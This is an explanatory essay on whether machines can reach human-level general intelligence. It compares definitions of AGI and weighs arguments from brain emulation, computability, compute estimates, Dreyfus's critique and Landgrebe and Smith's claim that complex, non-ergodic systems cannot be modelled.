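# Can machines reach human-level general intelligence, and is it sensible to try?

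## What is being claimed and what is disputed

Human-level general intelligence, usually called artificial general intelligence or AGI, means that a single artificial system has all the cognitive abilities of an adult human, at adult level or better. Cognitive abilities are what a mind can do, such as reason, learn, remember, plan or perceive, as distinct from what it wants or tends to do. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, but it does not qualify because it can do nothing else. Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers and philosophers have argued about whether anyone can build AGI and whether anyone should, partly because they have not always meant the same kind of machine.

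### Three definitions and one imagined clerk

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed version of the adult-human standard. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of today's neural networks, and Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of relying on them. Under their definition, a system is AGI if it can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of human test results. They take ten abilities from it: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing new long-term memories, retrieving old ones, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability counts for ten per cent of the score, and a system must score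 100 per cent to qualify as AGI.

Many of the tasks are everyday ones, such as recalling what someone said yesterday or judging which paper shape folds into a cube. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 57 per cent, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the total, because a system could score 90 per cent and still have a kind of amnesia. They also leave out motor skills and economic value, pointing out that the iPhone earned billions without being intelligent. They compare AI with one accomplished adult rather than with the combined knowledge of all educated adults, which keeps AGI distinct from superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans across nearly all cognitive work.

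Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed a blunter standard in 2005. His "employment test", which the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces, measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample of jobs includes paralegal, financial examiner and computer programmer, as well as dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that this was far too difficult, and his answer was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

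The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines artificial general intelligence in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because "systems" is plural, a group of specialized systems might qualify. They could also leave a good deal of work undone, since the definition covers only "most" of it. But matching human performance would not be enough, because the systems must "outperform" humans.

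Suppose a firm sells an artificial clerk that drafts contracts, writes software, keeps accounts and answers customers, all without supervision and better than the people who used to do this work. Suppose too that such desk work makes up most of the economy by value. The clerk has no body and remembers nothing from one day to the next. It is AGI by the charter's definition. It has made progress on Nilsson's test but has not passed, because it cannot do physical jobs such as washing dishes. It fails the adult-human standard, because without lasting memory it can score at most 90 per cent.

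If the clerk had a lasting memory and nothing else were missing, it would meet the adult-human standard, but it still couldn't help Nilsson's roofer. If it then lost its professional knowledge, it would be like a bright generalist who had never studied law or accounting. It would still meet the adult-human standard, which tests abilities rather than professional knowledge, but it would no longer meet the charter's standard, at least until it learned a profession or two.

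Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a similar exercise on a real claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions that count task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on psychological testing or on the efficiency of learning new skills, and it could not be settled under the economic ones without evidence that machines were replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results deserve some caution. However, the clerk example also shows, without relying on these results, that the answer depends on the definition.

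For the old dispute the adult-human standard is the best fit. People who say that no machine could ever equal a human mind are not making a claim about wages or dishwashing. (The standard has its own critics, who argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that human cognition is not general either, which would make "general" a misnomer.)

### Possible, attainable, worth aiming for

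Once AGI is defined, three questions remain. Is it possible in principle, meaning that no law of physics, logic or mathematics rules it out? Can people build it in practice, with the methods, data, computing power and time they could have? Is it worth trying to build? *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction that Wang still updates, separates similar questions about whether AGI is possible, how to achieve it, and whether to do so even if we know how.

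If a law of nature or logic forbids a machine with human-level general intelligence, nobody will ever build one. That is the only strict link between the answers. Otherwise, a "no" to one question gives little reason to answer "no" to another.

A demonstration that engineers will never reach AGI with any feasible amount of data or computing power would not show that AGI is impossible in principle. Perfect play at chess is possible in principle, because a mechanical procedure could work backwards from every finished position to the best opening move, but the game has more than 10^40 legal positions, and nobody expects to examine them all. Such a demonstration would also not show that trying to build AGI is pointless. Medical researchers try to eliminate diseases that they may never eliminate, and their partial successes are worth having. Even if AGI were impossible in principle, the attempt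 could still be worthwhile for what researchers discover along the way.

A "no" on whether the goal is worth having tells us even less about the other two questions. Most people who object to cloning human beings do not think that biology forbids it. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual reasons for building a human-level machine are morally unacceptable, because a machine with a human-like psychology could suffer and would probably fear death. In their view, building one out of curiosity imposes that risk on somebody else, and building one as a worker creates a slave. They also doubt that engineers can replicate human intelligence without first understanding how it works. That is a separate argument, and it makes the moral objection less pressing, since the objection matters most if the engineers would succeed. The complaint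 that humans are too unwise to be worth copying is also about whether the goal is worth having, and it would take a further argument to show anything about what is possible.

People do let their answer to one question influence their answer to another. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) responded to an early example, an objection he called "Heads in the Sand", which holds that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so we should hope and believe that there can be none. Turing thought that people who reasoned this way needed consolation more than refutation.

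### Ability and consciousness

In Musser's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who now speak of AGI mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. Under the adult-human standard, the dispute is about what a machine can do, not whether it has an inner life.

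The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a machine could answer questions well without understanding them. In his thought experiment, the Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. His answers look like a native speaker's, yet he understands none of it. Searle concludes that a computer, which also only follows rules for handling symbols, does not understand anything merely by running a program. Many philosophers reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and room. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head and still understand nothing. Both sides accept that the answers are good. If Searle is right, a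 machine could match an adult on all ten abilities without any understanding or experience, and it would still count as AGI. Consciousness would matter to the dispute about ability only if some ability required it, and in that case there should be something that a machine without consciousness could not do. Consciousness does matter a great deal to the moral objection raised by Dietrich and colleagues.

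### Algorithms and how a language model learns

Several attempts to prove that AGI is impossible depend on claims about what computers can compute. An algorithm is a finite list of steps, such as those for long division, so exact that someone can follow them without any insight. A problem is computable if some algorithm correctly solves every instance of it in a finite number of steps, with no limit on how many steps or how much scratch paper it uses. In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and showed that a single "universal" machine can do the work of all the others. This is why the same laptop can do tax returns and play chess. He also showed that some problems have no algorithm. For example, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

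Computability is a weak standard because it ignores time and other resources. Dietrich and colleagues remark that if AGI meant the ability to compute anything computable, within the limits of the machine's resources, a laptop would already be an AGI. AIXI is at the opposite extreme. It is a mathematical specification of an ideal general agent, which Wang lists among the field's projects, and it is not computable, so no machine can run it exactly. The interesting question, between these extremes, is whether a program exists that would give a real computer the abilities of an adult, and whether anyone can find it.

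The search now centres on large language models (LLMs), and nobody writes the rules of an LLM by hand. An LLM is a neural network, a very long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. A training program then feeds the network real text, cut into words or pieces of words called tokens, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program looks up the token that really did come next and computes a penalty:

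penalty = −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gave to the actual next token.

If the text reads "she put the kettle on the stove" and the network gave "stove" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3; at 0.9 it would be about 0.1. The program uses calculus to work out which way to adjust each weight to lower the penalty, adjusts them all, and repeats the process through trillions of tokens. The training distribution is the statistical source of those examples. Much of the argument about LLMs concerns how they cope with situations unlike anything in it.

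Developers usually then train the model further on examples of instructions carried out well. They also let it attempt problems in mathematics or programming, where software can check the answer, and adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The finished model is still an algorithm, which a computer runs step by step, like long division. But because an automatic search produced it, its makers have to test it to find out what it can do.

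Agüera y Arcas argues in Musser's article that predicting the next word is a special skill, because doing it well takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar. It helps to know some cookery, for example, when continuing a half-finished recipe. Joscha Bach, another researcher whom Musser interviewed, is unimpressed, because he thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. They are partly addressing different questions, since Agüera y Arcas is considering the range of things a model can do, and Bach how much it must read to learn to do them.

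### From founding ambition to company goal

Human-level intelligence was the aim of artificial intelligence research from the start. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test of behaviour. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. Turing asked how often the interrogator would be wrong if a machine took the man's part. Five years later, in 1955, four American researchers proposed the two-month summer study that gave artificial intelligence its name. The study, held at Dartmouth College in 1956, was based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it.

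According to Wang, the ambitious early projects fell short, and most of the field moved to special-purpose programs in the 1970s and 1980s. The original aim became an embarrassment. Ben Goertzel, who later helped to establish AGI as a research field, recalls in Musser's article that in the 1990s people thought anyone who "even talked about building real thinking machines" was "a nutcase". Some of the hostility was professional. Bryson, who joined a project at MIT in 1993 to build a human-like robot, says in *When I (was ?) build(ing) AGI* that talk of AGI often implied that mainstream AI had failed. Colleagues working on machine vision were unlikely to welcome that suggestion.

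The revival was slow. A book of papers that Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin appeared in 2006, and a workshop that year drew around 40 researchers. The same year, *Skeptic* magazine ran Kassan's *A.I. Gone Awry*, subtitled "The Futile Quest for Artificial Intelligence". Two years later, Nilsson (2008) still observed little work towards the human-level goal in his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. Companies then took up the goal. *The OpenAI Mission*, by Brockman and Sutskever, quotes the Dartmouth conjecture as the founding vision of AI and presents AGI as the purpose of their firm. In September 2026, Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", according to Franzen (2026) in *Welcome to the AGI era*.

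Some people still call trying to build human-level AI crazy, but not always for the same reason. Goertzel's colleagues in the 1990s meant that it could not be done, at least by anyone then alive, and that a serious scientist would not waste a career on it. A critic today may mean that it can be done but that doing it is reckless. In its charter, OpenAI also expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any careful project that comes close to AGI first.

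Trying to build machines with human-level general intelligence might be called crazy because it is impossible or because it is dangerous. It is hard to hold both objections at full strength, because human-level machines would have to be possible to be dangerous. But someone could consistently think that the attempt might fail and still leave behind half-capable systems that people trust too much. Each new ability a machine gains makes the claim of impossibility harder to defend and gives those who fear the danger more reason for concern.

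## The case that machines can match an adult human mind

The simplest reason to think that a machine could have all the cognitive abilities of an adult human is that humans appear to be made of ordinary matter that obeys ordinary physical laws, so a physical system can have those abilities. Whether people can build one out of different parts is an open question. There are two main arguments that they can. One is that a computer could reproduce what the brain does. The other is that people may not need to understand how the brain works, because evolution produced brains without any such understanding.

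### The brain as a physical system

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a version of the first argument. The brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and an emulated brain would be a human-level AI. To emulate a brain is to simulate its internal workings in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. As a claim about what is possible in principle, without any promise about dates, the argument has three premises:

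1. The brain is a physical system.
2. A computer can reproduce the relevant workings of that system closely enough.
3. What a system can do depends on how it works, whatever it is made of.

If all three are true, a computer with the right program could do everything cognitive that an adult can do.

The evidence for the first premise is familiar. Alcohol impairs judgement, a general anaesthetic stops thought, and a small stroke can leave someone able to write but unable to read. Dualists, who believe the mind is non-physical, can still reject the premise. But people can doubt AGI without being dualists. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible, and they describe their position as a strict form of materialism.

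A cochlear implant illustrates the third premise. It turns sound into electrical pulses and delivers them to the auditory nerve, roughly as healthy hair cells in the ear do. Nothing further along the nerve depends on whether a pulse came from a cell or an electrode. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reasons similarly about every cell in the brain. What happens inside a cell can affect how a person performs a task only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that responds to incoming signals with the same outgoing signals can therefore take over the cell's role, even if it leaves out most of the cell's chemistry.

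Searle would object that such a system understands nothing. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, and the adult-human standard is also largely behavioural. Landgrebe and Smith object that intelligence comes from a whole organism living in natural and social surroundings. They may be right about its origin, but people who become paralysed from the neck down keep their cognitive abilities, and engineers can give a machine cameras, microphones and, if necessary, a robot body. The need for surroundings therefore makes the engineering harder but doesn't make the third premise false.

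### The Church-Turing thesis and Deutsch's principle

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. People often defend it with the Church-Turing thesis, which the logician Alonzo Church and Turing proposed independently in the mid-1930s. According to the thesis, a Turing machine, the imaginary device with a tape, can carry out any algorithm that a person could follow with pencil and paper. Even Searle thought that a digital computer could simulate the brain, and that this "follows trivially" from the thesis.

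The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997, revised 2023) explains why this does not follow. Church and Turing were concerned with what a human clerk can work out by rote, which in 1936 was the job of a "computer". Their arguments have no bearing on whether nature contains processes that no clerk could work out, even with unlimited paper. If somebody had already written down the brain's workings as exact steps, the thesis would imply that a computer could follow them. But the second premise is partly about whether such steps exist.

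The physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle that does cover the brain. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), he proposed that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate any finite physical system that could exist. An ordinary digital computer cannot do this in a world of classical physics, because a quantity such as voltage could take any value in a continuous range, and there are infinitely more such values than possible inputs to a Turing machine. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as anyone knows, it could simulate every real finite system.

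A weaker version for ordinary computers requires only that they can simulate any finite physical system to any specified accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an open question. In 1981, for example, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying a standard equation of physics can start from a computable state and then behave in a way that no Turing machine can simulate. Nobody knows whether that starting state could occur in nature.

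Landgrebe and Smith first object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They are right, and Deutsch similarly regards it as an empirical claim with the same status as the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it directly, but physicists would have to give it up if it conflicted with a theory that had survived its own tests. No law of physics has a mathematical proof, so the lack of one is little reason to doubt the principle. It does mean that nobody can use the principle to prove that AGI is possible.

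However, the physical argument requires much less than Deutsch's principle, which covers every finite physical system. The argument only has to cover the brain processes that affect what a person can do. An uncomputable wave would matter to it only if brains used something like that wave.

Perfect accuracy is also unnecessary, because the brain is noisy. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the voltage across a neuron's membrane has only 6 or 7 bits of resolution, or about 100 distinguishable levels. A signal that reaches a synapse, the junction between two neurons, triggers the release of a chemical messenger only some of the time, and at some synapses less than one time in ten. With this much noise, an ability is unlikely to depend on the fortieth decimal place of a voltage.

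Turing gave a similar answer in 1950 to the objection that the nervous system is continuous and a digital computer is not. He imagined asking a continuous machine for the value of π. A digital computer could not predict exactly what that machine would print, but it could choose at random among values close to 3.14, with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would find it hard to tell the two apart. A simulated brain would likewise satisfy the second premise by saying things the original person could easily have said, even if they were not exactly what that person would have said.

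The physicist Roger Penrose believes that human thought depends on physics that no computer can simulate. Chalmers also replies that, even if Penrose is right, the argument for human-level AI doesn't require the machine to be a conventional computer, so engineers could try to build a device that uses the same physics.

### Whether anyone needs to copy 10^26 particles

The second objection from Landgrebe and Smith is more serious. Simulating a physical system requires the equations that govern it and its starting state. For a brain, they say, this means the quantum state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has those equations or can measure that state.

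They do not claim that a computer with this information would be unable to calculate the brain's behaviour, and they accept that their thesis is compatible with simulation being possible in principle. So although they call AGI mathematically impossible, their objection is about what people can achieve in practice, and it does not refute the in-principle argument.

The objection does seem decisive against a plan to copy a brain particle by particle. But a copy could be much coarser. Carlsmith reports some very rough estimates, by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of the computing power required at different levels of detail:

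| What the simulation represents | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Average activity in populations of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons firing | 10^18 |
| The chemistry of metabolism | 10^25 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that the necessary level of detail lay between the second and third rows. People who attend such workshops are probably more optimistic than most, but the range is wide, and even its most detailed end is far coarser than single molecules.

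Copying at a coarser level is routine with computers. Emulators let a modern laptop run games written for 1980s consoles by reproducing what the old processor did with each instruction, without simulating the electrons in its transistors. This works because people designed the processor and know which details matter. Nobody knows which details matter in the brain, and it may be hard to find out. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested standard neuroscience methods on a simulated 6502, a simple processor from early home computers. They could observe and change anything in it, but the methods did not meaningfully explain how it processed information.

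The small worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet by 2020, according to Carlsmith, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions. The human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons. I expect the worm to be a bigger problem for believers in brain emulation than the 10^26 particles, because it shows that simulating a brain at a coarser level is still hard.

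Landgrebe and Smith also object that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and could not predict an open environment. But people cannot predict one either, so a simulated accountant who coped with surprises about as well as a real one would meet the adult-human standard.

### How much computing power the brain's tasks might take

Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, assuming that somebody had the right software. He measured it in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition, on two numbers. One of his methods starts with the synapses:

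10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second at each = 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second.

In the simplest model, each signal raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition. That gives 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers 10^13 to 10^17 plausible after allowing for more complicated synapses, what determines when neurons fire, and learning. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He warns that these are rough estimates and that neuroscientists have no consensus.

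Carlsmith's example of a current chip in 2020 was the V100, which cost about $10,000 and performed about 10^14 FLOP/s. Ten of them would have reached his central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. Nvidia rates its more recent B200 at about 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, which Carlsmith guesses is precise enough. On paper, one B200 provides more than four times his central estimate. Reaching 10^17 FLOP/s would take about 22 B200s, and reaching 10^21 would take about 220,000.

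The comparison leaves out memory. Storing the strength of each synapse in a single byte would take 100 to 1,000 terabytes, and a B200 chip holds less than 0.2 terabytes. Even if one chip could do the arithmetic, it would take roughly 500 to 5,000 chips to store the strengths, and they would have to move all that data quickly enough. A machine that worked differently from a brain might need much less memory.

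The comparison also leaves out the computation needed for training. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that used about 10^10 operations to classify a picture, but about 10^19, a billion times as many, to learn how. More hardware also doesn't provide the right software, which Chalmers in 2010 considered the biggest bottleneck.

### What the universal approximation theorem shows

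Neural networks might seem to solve the software problem, because a mathematical result known as the universal approximation theorem shows that they can represent an enormous range of functions. The simplest version concerns a network with one hidden layer:

g(x) = C · σ(A · x + b)

Here x is a list of input numbers. Each hidden unit uses its weights in A and b to compute a weighted sum of the inputs, then applies the nonlinear function σ to that sum. The weights in C combine the results. If σ is continuous and not a polynomial, then for any continuous function f, any closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error ε > 0, some network of this form has an output g(x) that differs from f(x) by less than ε everywhere in that range.

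To see why, suppose σ is a steep S-shaped curve, so that each hidden unit acts like a switch that turns on when the input passes some value. If one unit switches on at noon and another cancels it at five past, together they produce a bump five minutes wide. With enough bumps of the right heights, a network can trace the temperature over a day.

If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, it seems a large enough network could represent it. But a plain table of answers is almost as versatile, and knowing that a suitable table exists does not help anyone write it. A table with 1,000 rows can describe the day's temperature quite well, but with ten inputs, each taking 1,000 values, it would need 10^30 rows, and nobody could fill it in.

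Landgrebe and Smith likewise point out that the theorem does not show that training a network on a finite amount of data will ever find the right weights. They add that it covers only fixed functions on a bounded range of inputs, whereas natural systems keep changing, and that it assumes there is a stable function to approximate. The last point is less convincing on its own. People answer the same question differently on different days, but a network can take its memory of earlier events as part of its input, so its answers can change too. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that human behaviour is a non-ergodic process, so past data may be a poor guide to it. This is a separate argument about learning, and they agree that the theorem shows that the capacity to represent functions is not the bottleneck.

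### Evolution and the child machine

Evolution produced human-level intelligence at least once, without equations, measurements or a goal. Chalmers's second argument for human-level AI is that if an unintelligent process could find the right "software", people, who can use foresight as well as trial and error, should be able to find it too, and probably much faster.

AGI requires the abilities of an adult human, and a machine could have those without being a model of any human, just as an aeroplane can fly without being a model of a bird. This avoids the problem of the 10^26 particles. It is also a reply to Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that no computer can reproduce a complex system's behaviour without an adequate model of it, because computers run algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models.

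In 1950 Turing proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. He estimated that about sixty programmers, working for fifty years without wasting anything, might write a program that could play his imitation game, but he wanted a quicker way. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would try one child machine after another, keeping the changes that helped. Turing compared the machine's structure to inherited material, the changes to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected this to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds a weakness can often think of a change that might fix it.

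Turing's comparison of a child's brain to a blank notebook was probably too hopeful. Babies are born with a good deal of mechanism that took evolution a very long time to produce, and a learning machine also needs suitable built-in assumptions, called an inductive bias, to generalise from limited examples. But Turing was right that machines can learn what nobody knows how to program. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level from about five million games against itself, and its designers could not have written down how to play that well. No linguist has ever written a complete set of rules for English, yet LLMs write grammatical English. Landgrebe and Smith accept that LLMs are partial models of a complex system and get syntax mostly right, but they deny that anyone could extend such models to the whole of human cognition.

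The evolutionary argument is a weaker guide to what people can achieve in practice. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years and an immense number of animals, and it may also have been extremely lucky. Anyone who wonders how likely intelligence was to evolve must live on a planet where it did, even if it failed to evolve on a trillion others. So the existence of humans proves that unguided processes can produce general intelligence, but it is little evidence of how often they do. AI developers, however, can aim directly at intelligence, study existing brains, and train their systems on what people have written.

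In *"Artificial General Intelligence": an extremely brief FAQ*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2024) says it is "almost certainly true" that future algorithms on silicon chips will be able to do everything that human brains can do, including inventing new science and skilfully operating a robot after very little practice. He does not think ChatGPT is such a system, and he makes no claim about how soon one will arrive. To people who think this sounds like science fiction, he replies that heavier-than-air flight sounded like science fiction in 1800. The comparison proves little by itself, because plenty of other things that sounded like science fiction have never happened. But birds already showed in 1800 that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and brains are the same kind of evidence for AGI.

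Landgrebe and Smith would answer that much human skill is unconscious, and that nobody could ever collect the data to train a machine in it. But children learn to ride a bicycle by trying and falling off, not from collected data, and a robot can learn the same way.

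## The argument that human intelligence cannot be modelled

Some critics think that much of human intelligence is beyond any machine, however it learns. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early case for this in the 1960s, while teaching at MIT, then a centre of AI research. His arguments were philosophical. Landgrebe and Smith have recently used mathematics to argue for a stronger conclusion.

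### Dreyfus and the skills nobody can write down

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, comparing AI research to alchemy. He published the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. He criticised symbolic AI, the main approach at the time, in which programmers represent facts as symbols and write explicit rules for combining them. For example, a medical program might contain the rule that a patient with a fever and a stiff neck may have meningitis.

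Dreyfus thought that such rules capture only a small part of intelligence, which he called "knowing-that". People use it when they work through a problem step by step, as with a tax form. Most of the time they rely on "knowing-how", for example to recognise a face, drive to work or find the right thing to say. In Dreyfus's view, a skilled person sizes up the situation and responds without consulting any rules. The response depends on a background of bodily habits, goals and culture, which makes some things stand out as important. Nobody can write this background down in full, because each rule needs more rules about when it applies. For example, drivers should stop at a red light, unless a police officer is waving them through or the light has been stuck for ten minutes.

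Neural networks answered a good part of Dreyfus's argument. He was probably right that people can't write down most of their know-how, but that doesn't stop computers from acquiring it. A neural network can learn to recognise faces without anyone writing rules about noses, and Dreyfus agreed in 1992 that such methods could capture some of the tendencies that expertise depends on. Symbolic AI, which relied on written rules, did run into trouble, and Landgrebe and Smith say in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that Dreyfus was right about it from the beginning.

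Turing answered this kind of argument in 1950. Failing to find the laws of human behaviour does not show that there are none, and he knew of no circumstances in which anyone could say "We have searched enough."

In a 2007 paper, Dreyfus added a criticism that neural networks have not resolved. He argued that an intelligent machine would have to recognise what is relevant in an open-ended situation, and that people can do this because things matter to them, as creatures with bodies, needs, pains and a culture. A chess program never faces this problem, because the rules of chess fix in advance what could be relevant. A network trained on text has no needs of its own, so it does not meet Dreyfus's requirement. It may not have to, because his account of how people recognise relevance does not rule out other ways of doing it. People write constantly about what matters to them, and a system without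 a body could learn from this writing that a smell of gas is more urgent than an unanswered email.

### From complex systems to impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith go much further than Dreyfus. They claim that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general cognitive performance of a crow, let alone a person. Slightly simplified, their argument is:

1. AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
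2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (roughly, the brain and the rest of the central nervous system) in software.
3. Emulating a system in software requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.

It follows that AGI is impossible. Faster computers would not help, because a computer can only run a model that somebody has obtained.

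Landgrebe and Smith distinguish complex systems, such as organisms, the weather and the stock market, from logic systems, such as airliners. An airliner is a logic system despite its enormous number of parts, because engineers can predict what it will do from explicit equations. Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven properties their book uses to identify complex systems. The parts and boundaries of a complex system change over time. It has different kinds of parts, which interact in different ways. Several physical forces act in it at once. A supply of energy keeps it from settling down. The line between it and its surroundings keeps shifting. It is chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start can become a large one later. Finally, it is non-ergodic, which takes more explaining.

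Landgrebe and Smith also distinguish three kinds of impossibility. Something is technically impossible if present technology cannot do it, physically impossible if it would break a law of physics, and mathematically impossible if mathematics rules out a solution. Technical impossibility can be temporary. Their example was controlled nuclear fusion with a positive energy output, and in December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, though much less than the lasers had drawn from the grid. Mathematical impossibility is permanent, and one example is Turing's proof that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith say that AGI is impossible in the same sense.

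### A gamble that grows on average and ruins its players

A process is ergodic, with respect to some quantity X, if the long-run average of X along one history equals the average over all possible histories:

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average of X over a single history of length T, as T grows without limit. The right side, E[X], is the average over all possible histories. Rolling a fair die is ergodic. One person who rolls it 6,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who roll it once each.

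Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average over all players grows by 5 per cent a round:

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

But a single player who keeps playing will win about half the time and lose about half the time. One win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the growth factor per round is:

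√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

This is a loss of about 5 per cent a round. If everybody starts with £100, the two averages soon move apart:

| Rounds played | Average over all players | Player with equal wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | £110.25 | £90.00 |
| 10 | £162.89 | £59.05 |
| 100 | about £13,150 | £0.52 |

A few very lucky players hold nearly all the money. After 100 rounds only about one player in seven has more than £100, and after 1,000 rounds fewer than one in 5,000 does. Someone who looked only at the average would recommend the gamble, although it ruins almost everyone who keeps playing.

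The gamble is non-ergodic but very easy to model, as the table shows. The trouble comes from averaging the wrong quantity. The logarithm of each round's multiplier has the same average, about −0.053, whether one follows a single player for a long time or looks at all the players in one round. Landgrebe and Smith fairly warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. But this means that non-ergodicity alone does not make a process impossible to model, so their argument has to rest mostly on the irregularity of those systems.

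### When the world moves on

The connection to machine learning is that a learning system is trained on the past and used in the future. During training, a program makes the average error on n examples as small as it can:

training error = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ the right answer, f(xᵢ) the system's answer, and ℓ a penalty for the difference. For an LLM, ℓ is the penalty for giving the real next token a low probability. The developers care about the error on new cases. Statistical theory lets them estimate this error from the examples, provided that the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples.

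Suppose a railway company trains a program on ten years of passenger numbers, up to the end of 2019. The program accounts for Mondays, school holidays and snow, and its error is tiny. In the spring of 2020 it predicts full trains, but the trains are empty. Nothing was wrong with the training, but low error on past data didn't guarantee accurate predictions after conditions changed. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are always changing in this way. They conclude that nobody can ever take an adequate sample of what human intelligence produces, so the distribution a machine meets in use will always differ from the one it learned from.

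They are right that there is no guarantee. But they infer too quickly that the distribution has changed because the process is non-ergodic. In the gamble, the odds are the same in the millionth round as in the first, so a program that learned them from early rounds would still have them right.

The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean that the system will fail. That depends on how much stays the same, and on whether the system has learned the part that does. A program that has learned to add, rather than memorised sums, can add numbers it never saw in training. An LLM can make sense of most newspapers from the year after its training data ends, because grammar, geography and human motives hardly change in a year. The railway company can also retrain its program in the summer of 2020. A system that keeps learning would still have no guarantee, but it could correct itself. The argument is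 therefore strongest against a system that stops learning when its training ends, which makes GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories more worrying than its other gaps.

In their October 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith also predict that suitable tests would show machines cannot cope with token sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false. Most twenty-word sentences that people type to a chatbot have never been written before, and LLMs handle them routinely. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean that machines will fail in new kinds of situation. Unlike a mathematical result, that is a forecast about machines that experiments could prove wrong.

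### Whether brains would fail the same test

Human brains also learn from a limited sample of a non-ergodic world. A forty-year-old has a few decades of experience, all from a world that has since changed, and no theorem guarantees that any of it will be useful tomorrow. If learning this way ruled out general intelligence, people would not have it either.

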